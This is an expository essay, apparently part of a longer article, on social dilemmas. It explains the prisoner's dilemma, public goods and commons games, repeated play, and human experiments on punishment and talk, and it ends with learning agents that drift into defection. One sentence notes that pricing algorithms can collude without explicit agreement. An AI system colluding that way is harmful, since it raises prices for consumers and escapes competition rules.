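# Social dilemmas and how to make machines cooperate in them

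## What is a social dilemma, and why do individual and collective interests diverge?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts that way. Psychologists, economists and biologists have long studied social dilemmas among people and animals, and computer scientists now study them among machines that learn from experience.

In Eugene, Oregon, pollution alerts used to include a request that residents walk or cycle instead of driving. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so a resident who drives breathes the same air as one who cycles, and has the easier journey. Each resident is therefore better off driving, whatever the neighbours do. But if everyone drives, the smog stays, and they would all have preferred that everyone cycled.

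The psychologist Robyn Dawes used the case to illustrate a definition that later researchers have mostly kept or adapted. Dawes (1980) sets out two conditions in *Social Dilemmas*. Each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, no matter what the others do, and all individuals get a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. Cooperating means bearing a cost that benefits the group, and defecting means acting for oneself at the group's expense. Household heating in an energy shortage fits the definition. Dawes thought academic publishing does too, because untenured professors do best by publishing every mediocre article they can, and everybody then has to wade through the result.

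The conditions are easy to write down. In a group of N people, let C(m) be the payoff to a cooperator when m people cooperate, and D(m) the payoff to a defector. The group faces a social dilemma if

- D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, so that a person always loses by becoming one more cooperator, and
- D(0) < C(N), so that universal cooperation beats universal defection.

Both lines compare a person's payoff only with other payoffs to the same person, so we don't have to judge whether a driver's convenience outweighs a cyclist's cough.

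### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, came up with the story that made it famous, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent.

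The encyclopedia also has a version without criminals. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap. Suppose that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, both end up with 2, the reward for mutual cooperation (R). If both keep their caps, both have 1, the punishment for mutual defection (P). If only one hands over a cap, the other has two caps worth 3 in total, the temptation payoff (T), and the giver has nothing, the "sucker" payoff (S).

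| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | Rose 2, Bill 2 | Rose 0, Bill 3 |
| **Rose defects** | Rose 3, Bill 0 | Rose 1, Bill 1 |

If Bill gives up his cap, Rose gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by giving it up. If Bill keeps his, she gets 1 by keeping hers and 0 by giving it up. Keeping is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Bill faces the same payoffs, so if both follow their own interest, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by giving up their caps.

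Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to cooperation.

Defection is better for Rose whatever Bill does, so she does not need to know what he wants or whether he is rational. By this logic, promising each other beforehand to swap would not help either. Unless something enforces the promise, breaking it still gives 3 rather than 2.

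This argument assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. Dawes distinguished payoffs, the money or comfort that a choice brings, from utilities, which include everything a person cares about, such as conscience and other people's welfare. He remarked that few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. Two players who feel that way about each other may face no dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. The payoffs determine only what a purely selfish player would do, so experiments are needed to find out how people actually play.

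### Greed and fear

A player has two reasons to defect. Against a cooperator, defecting brings the extra gain of exploitation, T − R, which game theorists call greed. Against a defector, it avoids the loss of being exploited, P − S, which they call fear. Both terms refer only to payoff differences, not feelings, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* points out. In the caps game, both equal 1.

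Other games contain only one of the two motives, and to cover them researchers often use a wider definition than Dawes's. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game as a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
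3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The caps game meets all the conditions. The third holds because 2R (4) is greater than T + S (3), so Bill and Rose would not do better than swapping if they agreed to rob each other on alternate days. Leibo and colleagues also give payoffs for two other classic games, chicken and the stag hunt, which are shown here beside the caps game.

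| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. A driver who is sure the other will swerve does best to go straight, but one who expects the other to go straight should swerve, because a crash is the worst outcome for both. Players therefore have a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, and the game tends towards outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

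The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who is certain the partner will stay has no reason to leave, but doubt about the partner can make the hare the better choice. With the payoffs in the table, a hunter should go for the stag only if the partner is more likely than not to do the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, and the hunter needs to be at least three-quarters sure of the partner.

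Neither game is a social dilemma under Dawes's stricter definition, because neither has a dominant strategy. All three games are still worth considering because they call for different remedies. A credible assurance that the partner will cooperate solves the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance doesn't lead a selfish player to cooperate, because defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and cooperating earns only 2. Some game theorists, including Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden, have concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of the problem of cooperation, since a true prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium.

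### Public goods

Clean air, national defence and highway safety involve far more than two parties. The public goods game is the standard model for such goods. For example, four players might start with 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. An experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four players, including any who put nothing in.

If all four players contribute everything, the pot of 80 tokens becomes 128 and each player leaves with 32. If nobody contributes, each leaves with the original 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors leave with only that share, while the free rider, who benefits from others' contributions without contributing, also keeps the original 20 and leaves with 44.

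| Players who contribute all 20 | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

The payoffs in the table satisfy Dawes's conditions. If a player's three partners all contribute, the player earns 32 tokens by contributing and 44 by holding back. If none of the partners contribute, the payoffs are 8 and 20. Contributing always lowers a player's own payoff by 12 tokens, yet each player earns more when everyone contributes (32) than when no one does (20).

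Individual and collective interests diverge because the contributor pays the whole cost and gets back only a fraction of the benefit. A token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, which the experimenter splits into four shares of 0.4. The contributor therefore loses 0.6, while the other three players gain 1.2 between them without paying anything. The group has a net gain of 0.6, but the player who decides whether to contribute is the one who loses.

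The game is therefore a dilemma only if the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing shrinks the group's total. In a group of four, if the multiplier is above 4, each contributor gets back more than they put in, so even a selfish player would contribute. With the multiplier fixed, the dilemma gets worse as the group grows. Among forty players, each token would return only 0.04 to its contributor. Real public goods may not behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks that each additional unit of a good is usually worth less than the last, so the temptation to free ride depends on how many others already contribute, not on how many players there are.

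The four-player public goods game is equivalent to playing the caps game once with each of the other three players, at four tokens to the point, plus a fixed sum that everybody gets regardless. A full contribution costs a player 12 tokens and gives 8 to each of the others, so the player gives up 4 tokens for every 8 that another player receives. Handing over a cap has the same ratio, since it costs 1 point and gives the other player 2. Dawes cites a proof by Henry Hamburger that games of this regular form are equivalent to playing a separate prisoner's dilemma against every other member of the group.

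Some public goods are provided only if contributions reach a threshold. In an election, for example, one more vote matters only if it decides the result. If supporters of a candidate knew how the others would vote, a voter who could tip the result would have a selfish reason to turn out, and there would be a second equilibrium in which just enough people vote. In a large electorate nobody knows this, so each voter again expects the candidate to win or lose regardless of their vote.

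### The commons

A dilemma can also arise when people gain by imposing a loss on the group. Dawes describes a game in which three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs every player, including the holder, $1. Each player does better by choosing red, whatever the others choose, yet if all three choose red they end up with nothing, when they could have had $1 each by all choosing blue. A factory owner deciding whether to pollute faces roughly the same choice.

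When people take from a stock that can run out, the damage accumulates. The classic statement of this problem is ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay in *Science*, part of which circulates as *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*. Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, but all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of it. Herdsmen who reason this way keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

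Dawes noticed that the sum is incomplete, because a tragedy requires the total damage from an extra animal to be greater than the gain to its owner. If the damage were smaller, adding the animal would make the group richer. In his example, ten herdsmen each graze one bull on a common, and the bulls weigh 1,000 pounds each, or 10,000 in all. An eleventh bull reduces every animal to 900 pounds and the total to 9,900. The herdsman who added it now has two bulls weighing 1,800 pounds together, a gain of 800, while the other nine herdsmen have lost 100 pounds each.

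The losses grow as more herdsmen add bulls. Suppose there are ten herdsmen and each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal on the pasture. The second herdsman to add a bull gains 700 pounds, the third gains 600, and so on down to the eighth, who gains 100. By then there are eighteen bulls weighing 200 pounds each, and the total has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 3,600. Each of the eight profited at the time from adding a bull, but each now owns 400 pounds of cattle instead of the original 1,000.

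Self-interest can also benefit others, as when Adam Smith's butcher and baker seek their own gain and their customers get dinner. Dawes thought that Smith and Hardin did not disagree about human nature but were describing different situations. Hardin's herdsmen harm others by more than they themselves profit. Economists call such side effects, whether good or harmful, externalities.

A pasture also differs from a public goods game in what counts as the best result. In the public goods game, the group earns most when everybody contributes everything. On a pasture, collective welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, is highest at some moderate level of grazing, because an unused pasture feeds nobody. Cooperation on a commons therefore means limiting use rather than ending it, and somebody has to decide who must cut back and by how much. Hardin listed ways to do this for America's crowded national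 parks, including sale, auction, lottery and queue, and thought all of them objectionable. Ruin is also less certain than Hardin suggests. His pasture has no rules of access, but the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* notes that many communities do regulate access and have used a common resource without exhausting it. Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2009 for work on such cases.

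### Repeated play

So far, Bill and Rose have met only once. If they expect to face the same choice again, defecting now can leave a player worse off later.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that another round follows, and that both players adopt a strict rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Game theorists call this rule the grim trigger. John Nash had already described it in the early 1950s, in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that Flood printed as a footnote. If both players keep cooperating, each can expect

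R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and after that only P, since the other never cooperates again. The expected total is

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the caps payoffs, the right-hand side is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. If the chance of another round is 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20 and defection is worth 12. If the chance is 0.25, cooperation is worth about 2.7 and defection is worth about 3.3, so the threat is too weak to keep a selfish player cooperating.

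A player using tit-for-tat threatens a milder punishment. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so a defector who returns to cooperation is soon forgiven. This forgiveness lets the other player cheat in another way, by alternating between defection and cooperation to collect 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, alternating also stops being profitable once the chance of another round reaches one half.

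Tit-for-tat became famous after the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts in the early 1980s to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated game. It won, and then won a second tournament with 63 entries, whose authors all knew the first results. Its reputation has since declined. When other researchers reran the contest under similar rules in the mid-2000s, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of fifty. No strategy is best against all opponents, and how well one does depends on which others are entered.

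The calculation also holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that it is round 100, selfish players defect in that round because nothing they do in it can be punished or rewarded later. Their choices in round 99 then can't influence round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even when the game has no known last round, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, however likely the next round is, because the best reply to someone who will never cooperate is never to cooperate either. There are also many equilibria in between. The folk theorem implies that, when the future matters enough, both players can cooperate in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

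Repetition changes the game's incentives, which we can see by treating the choice of a long-run strategy as a single move. Suppose the chance of another round is three-quarters, and each player picks either the grim trigger or permanent defection. Two grim players expect a total of 8 each. A permanent defector gets 6 against a grim player, who gets 3, and two permanent defectors get 4 each. In the earlier notation, R = 8, T = 6, P = 4 and S = 3. Exploiting a cooperator now gives a lower payoff than cooperating with one, but cooperating with a defector is still worse than defecting too. Repetition has removed the greed motive but not the fear motive, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Whether the players cooperate now depends on what each expects the other to do.

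Dawes doubted that any of this carries over to larger groups. In a repeated game for two, a defection harms one known person, who knows who did it and can retaliate. In a city full of drivers, the harm is spread across many people, the defector may be anonymous, and nobody can retaliate against the defector alone. The public goods game illustrates this last problem. Suppose that one of four players free rides and that one of the three contributors retaliates by holding back too. The free rider's payoff drops from 44 to 36. The two players who are still contributing drop from 24 to 16, so each loses 8, the same as the free rider, and to them the retaliator looks like a second free rider.

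### Machines that learn, and dilemmas that unfold over time

A machine can end up in a social dilemma just by learning from payoffs, without reasoning about them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, becoming more likely to repeat actions that turned out well. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's experiments on animals in the late nineteenth century. In the paper's learning model, players adjust their behaviour using only their own past choices and payoffs, not the other player's.

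Training produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual goal as a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. This factor has the same mathematical effect as the probability of another round, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter an agent that discounts heavily.

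Training with several agents requires deciding which agents learn together. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. An independent learner trains on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. If a partner begins to retaliate, an action that used to be rewarded no longer is, and nothing in the independent learner's training represents the retaliation as a response to its own behaviour.

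Social dilemmas among learning agents are mixed-motive cases, where each agent has its own reward and the rewards partly agree and partly conflict. Du and colleagues distinguish these cases from teams whose members all receive one shared reward, and from contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), who survey social dilemmas with distributed AI systems in mind, add that understanding them matters for dealing with pricing algorithms that collude without explicit agreement.

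The games described so far give each player two labelled choices, cooperate or defect. Outside the laboratory, choices are seldom labelled this way. A fishing crew decides where to sail, how long to stay out and when to turn back, and it adjusts as it goes while seeing only part of what other crews are doing. Whether the crew overfishes, and by how much, depends on what it does over the whole season rather than on any single cast of the net.

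Leibo and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, devised the sequential social dilemma to capture this. They start from a Markov game, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward for each player. They then choose two non-overlapping sets of policies, Π^C for cooperation and Π^D for defection. Each player follows a policy from one of these sets, and the players' long-run rewards give the payoffs in the table. Two cooperative policies each earn R, and two defecting policies each earn P. When a defecting policy meets a cooperative one, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs satisfy the same inequalities that define a dilemma with two labelled choices.

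To sort policies into the two sets, researchers need a measure of behaviour and two cut-offs. In one of DeepMind's test games, agents gather apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, and the measure is how often an agent fires. Policies that fire rarely count as cooperative, those that fire often count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. Researchers have to choose the measure, and a different one could put different policies in each set and change the four totals. Whether a game qualifies as a social dilemma therefore depends partly on a prior judgement about which behaviour is selfish.

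## Why do people struggle to cooperate, and what helps them?

A purely selfish player would put nothing into the pot of a public goods game, yet most people begin by giving a fair amount. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions in the first rounds were 40% to 60% of what the players had. But by the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the others gave close to nothing.

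In 1988, the economist James Andreoni tested whether people contribute less over repeated rounds because they learn that free riding earns them more. When he restarted the game, contributions went back up, which is hard to explain if the players had simply learned to free ride. He later estimated that about half of early giving was intentional kindness rather than confusion. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey disagreed in 1997. They thought altruism played little part once they had allowed for players' mistakes.

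### Giving a little less than the others

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but prefer to contribute somewhat less. In the experiment, 140 students in Zurich played the four-player, 20-token game described earlier. Each student also filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. Real money depended on these answers, because the experimenters picked one member of each group and took that person's contribution from the table.

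About 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 23% were free riders, who gave nothing, however much the others gave. A further 12% gave more as the others did, but only up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds in groups that were reshuffled each time, and in each round they guessed what the others would give. They contributed an average of 8 tokens in the first round, and contributions then fell in all six sessions.

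The arithmetic of the tables shows why. Averaged over all the students, the answers come close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

If everybody followed this line and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, a group that started at 8 tokens would give 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 in the next three rounds and eventually settle at about 1.7. The real students' contributions fell more slowly. They revised their expectations only partway towards what they had just seen, and in actual play they gave more than their tables implied.

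Growing pessimism could have caused the same decline, so Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to separate the two explanations. When simulated players formed expectations as the students did but contributed exactly what they expected others to, contributions stayed near 8. When the players followed the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the lab. Most of the fall remained even when every simulated player was the same average conditional cooperator. In that case, though, contributions levelled off towards the end, while the students' kept dropping. Removing free riders would slow the decline but not stop it.

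But a good start can last. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds for *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*. A session paid between $3.75 and $11.09, and typical incomes were about $2 a day. Contributions split early into a high path and a low one, and players seldom moved between them. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than average in the first few rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. When the others gave one lempira more in one round, a player gave roughly one more in the next. The good starts may have lasted because this is close to the exact matching that kept contributions steady in the Zurich simulations. The Honduran players also stayed in the same groups of five throughout, so we can't attribute the contrast with Zurich to culture alone.

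### Punishment

In a group, a player who retaliates by withholding contributions hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider. Fehr and Gächter let players punish specific individuals instead. Their 112 students played ten rounds of the same game without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had given and could assign each of them up to ten penalty points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The punisher paid from 1 token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten.

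The option made a very large difference. It should have made none if the players were selfish and knew the others were too, because such players would never pay to use it in a game with a known end.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
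| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups gave everything they had, whereas 53% of the same students gave nothing in the final round without it. The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more the others fined them. In the fixed groups, players fined for giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

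Fehr and Gächter think people pay to punish strangers out of anger. Students punished even in the last round, and even when they knew they would never meet the same person twice. In a separate questionnaire, 33 people imagined meeting a group member who had given 2 while the other three gave between 14 and 18. Their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they imagined being the free rider themselves, the median anger they expected from others was 7. These answers are about imagined feelings, but they suggest that free riders expect to be punished.

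Fines destroy money, though, so more cooperation does not necessarily leave a group richer. In the first round with punishment, groups earned about 40% less than they did without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from round 4, but reshuffled groups did not until round 9. By the last round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones.

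Much of the later disagreement about punishment arose because researchers tested it under different conditions. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) addressed this by varying 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and the price of a fine. They covered 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, and matched each game with punishment to an otherwise identical game without it. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. But it lowered average welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In a second wave of experiments, the drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and only borderline statistically significant.

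The averages combine very different results. In the second wave, punishment cut welfare from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The older finding that punishment increases contributions holds up well, but punishment makes groups better off only in some settings.

### Talking

Players' ability to chat was the best predictor of whether punishment would help or harm in these experiments. Alsobay and colleagues also found that features of the game interacted. For instance, longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether the group could communicate.

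If people were purely selfish, talking should not help them cooperate, but experiments since the 1980s have found that it does. One of the best known is "Covenants with and without a Sword", published by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that agreements are only words unless someone can enforce them. Players in the experiments drew on a shared resource over many rounds. Talking face to face brought large gains even when nobody could punish. Players who could fine each other but not talk gained little after subtracting the cost of the fines, while groups that talked and chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

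Conditional cooperation is one explanation for why discussion helps. A promise does not bind a selfish player, but it can reassure someone who is willing to give and worries about being the only one. Discussion also lets a group agree on a fair share, so that anyone fined later knows why.

### A longer future

In theory, selfish players can sustain cooperation if another round is likely enough. To test this, experimenters let chance decide after each round whether the game goes on. Early experiments found a small effect. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 in 1978, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%.

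Roth and Murnighan's subjects had played only one repeated game in each condition. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled prisoner's dilemma data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 subjects who played several repeated games in a row. They then estimated how often people with that experience would cooperate in the first round under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

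| Estimated first-round cooperation | Chance of another round: 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long a repeated game is likely to last. With experience, people learn to defect when it will probably end soon and to cooperate when it probably won't.

People may not cooperate even when another round is likely enough that mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium. By the seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round when it could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. But in experiments with a three-quarters chance of another round, where it could always be an equilibrium, the rate ranged from 0 to 76%, depending on the payoffs.

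Dal Bó and Fréchette found a better predictor of cooperation, which is how unsure a player can be about the partner and still do best by cooperating. Suppose a player in the caps game must choose between the grim trigger and permanent defection. At the minimum chance of another round, one half, the grim trigger is worth choosing only if the player is certain that the partner has chosen it too. When the chance of another round is three-quarters, a one-third probability that the partner has chosen it is enough, and when the chance is nine-tenths, a one-ninth probability is enough. People cooperate at high rates only when cooperating would be the best choice even for a player who seriously doubts that the partner will cooperate.

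### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

Hardin thought ruin could be avoided, and he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Many readers thought the choice was between private ownership and state control. Ostrom studied how the users of real pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals had managed them themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had kept a shared resource going for centuries under their own rules.

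The Swiss village of Törbel held its alpine meadows in common. Under a rule that dates from 1517, no villager could send more cows to the meadows in summer than he could feed through the winter. Each household grew its own hay, so the rule tied the size of its herd to its hay supply, which neighbours could see and nobody could easily fake. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit, and he had a reason to check because he kept half of each fine.

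By comparing commons that lasted with others that failed, Ostrom arrived at eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. Everybody knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
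5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government leaves users free to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small local bodies work within bigger ones.

Hardin's open pasture meets none of the first five, so his argument may be right about such a pasture but apply poorly to Törbel.

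Later fieldwork has tested some items on the list. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman ran an experiment in Ugandan farming cooperatives, which Papamichalis and colleagues describe. Members gave more when they had elected the monitor who could punish them than when the experimenters had chosen one at random. In Ethiopia, groups that managed forests did better if their members put effort into monitoring and if more of those members were conditional cooperators.

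The field evidence is weaker on why individual users obey the rules when nobody is watching than on which commons survive. The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* points out that *Governing the Commons* and the research that followed it mostly treat a commons as a single unit and largely leave out the individual user's perspective.

### Do the results hold across countries?

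Most of the classic experiments used students in rich countries. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) tested 50,339 people in 125 countries on one decision, with samples chosen to represent each population. In the American version, people could take $100, or take $70 in the hope that another American they didn't know would do the same. If both took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% chose the $70. The share ranged from 28% in Egypt to over 90% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and it was higher in countries with more trust, stronger civic norms and better institutions.

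The willingness to cooperate with strangers is therefore not limited to Western students. The differences between countries are harder to interpret. A pair earns the most if both take the $100, so the choice is a dilemma only for people who care about the donation. Some of the variation may reflect how much people worry about the climate or trust the charity. Each choice was also unlikely to affect real money, because the researchers paid only a tenth of the participants in one randomly chosen country.

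A 2022 meta-analysis of more than 1,500 studies found hardly any difference between societies, and its country scores don't correlate with the new ones. Andre and colleagues argue that the older studies varied too much in their rules to compare countries, and that 85% of them used unrepresentative student samples. The new scores do agree loosely with *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, a 2021 prisoner's dilemma experiment with about 18,000 people that used money and the same procedure everywhere. A country one standard deviation higher on the new measure is only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in that experiment. The experiment also found that people favoured their compatriots over foreigners, to a similar degree in every country.

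Punishment seems to help cooperation less in some societies than in others, because people sometimes use it against cooperators. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared students in 15 countries and found that some of them fined people who had contributed a lot. These fines were most common where civic norms and the rule of law were weak.

### Five routes to cooperation

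Biologists ask how helping could evolve despite its cost to the helper. Let c be that cost and b the benefit to the recipient. In 2006, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described five mechanisms, each with a simple condition. *Kin selection* favours helping relatives if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. *Direct reciprocity*, in which people trade favours, works if the chance of another meeting exceeds c/b. *Indirect reciprocity*, in which people help those with a good reputation, works if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b. *Network reciprocity*, in which clusters of cooperators help each other, works if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours each individual has. *Group selection*, in which groups of cooperators outgrow other groups, works if b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. In the caps game, b is 2 and c is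 1, so direct reciprocity requires the chance of another meeting to exceed 1/2, which is also the threshold for the grim trigger. Some later lists, such as the one in *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, add enforcement through rewards and punishments as a sixth mechanism.

### What a machine starts without

People's choices in the laboratory depend on more than the payoff table. The Zurich students gave 8 tokens in the first round, before they had seen anyone else give, presumably because they had grown up among people who mostly do their share. An agent that starts reinforcement learning from scratch has no norm of doing its share.

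An agent trained on its own reward also feels no anger or guilt. People will pay to fine a free rider whom they will never meet again, but such an agent learns to do this only if fining has tended to increase its reward. Taking advantage of a partner lowers its reward only if the partner retaliates. Dawes distinguished payoffs from utilities, but for this kind of agent they are the same unless a designer includes other agents' welfare in the reward.

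Changing a program's reward is not enough to make reputation work. Villagers recognise each other and gossip, but a program can run as a thousand identical copies or come back under a new name. Others can judge it by its past conduct only if someone gives it a lasting identity and keeps a record they can consult. Punishment also requires that other agents can identify the offender and impose a loss it has been trained to avoid. Language models are a partial exception on norms because they learn many of them from human writing, but they can know a norm without having a reason to follow it.

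## What do machines learn when each trains for its own reward?

Two programs that each train for their own reward will usually learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest case, this follows from a few lines of algebra.

Let the programs play the caps game over and over without remembering earlier rounds. The first cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. The first program's average payoff is

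V = pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P.

To learn, the program nudges p in whichever direction raises V. The rate at which V changes with p is

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P).

R − T is the negative of greed and applies when the partner cooperates, while S − P is the negative of fear and applies when the partner defects. Both are negative in a prisoner's dilemma, so the rate is negative for every q. With the caps payoffs, it is −q − (1 − q), or −1. Every learning step therefore lowers cooperation, whatever the partner does.

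With these payoffs, V simplifies to 1 − p + 2q. Suppose both programs start by cooperating 90% of the time, which earns them 1.9 each, and each step changes a probability by 0.01. When the first program cooperates less, it gains 0.01 and the second loses 0.02. The second does the same to the first, so both finish the step 0.01 worse off. After 90 steps neither ever cooperates and both earn 1. Each program moved in its own best direction at every step, so a more efficient learner would only reach the bad outcome sooner.

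In the other two games from the first section, whether a program learns to cooperate more or less depends on how often its partner cooperates. With the chicken payoffs the rate is 1 − 2q, so a program learns to cooperate more if its partner cooperates less than half the time. In the stag hunt the rate is 2q − 1, so if both programs start out cooperating more than half the time, they both learn to hunt the stag.

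### What memory adds

The calculation holds q fixed while p changes. But a partner that remembers the last round can cooperate less after a defection, which lowers the defector's reward in the next round. A policy with one round of memory specifies a choice after each of the four possible outcomes. If none of the choices are random, there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. Five of them matter here (C means cooperate and D means defect).

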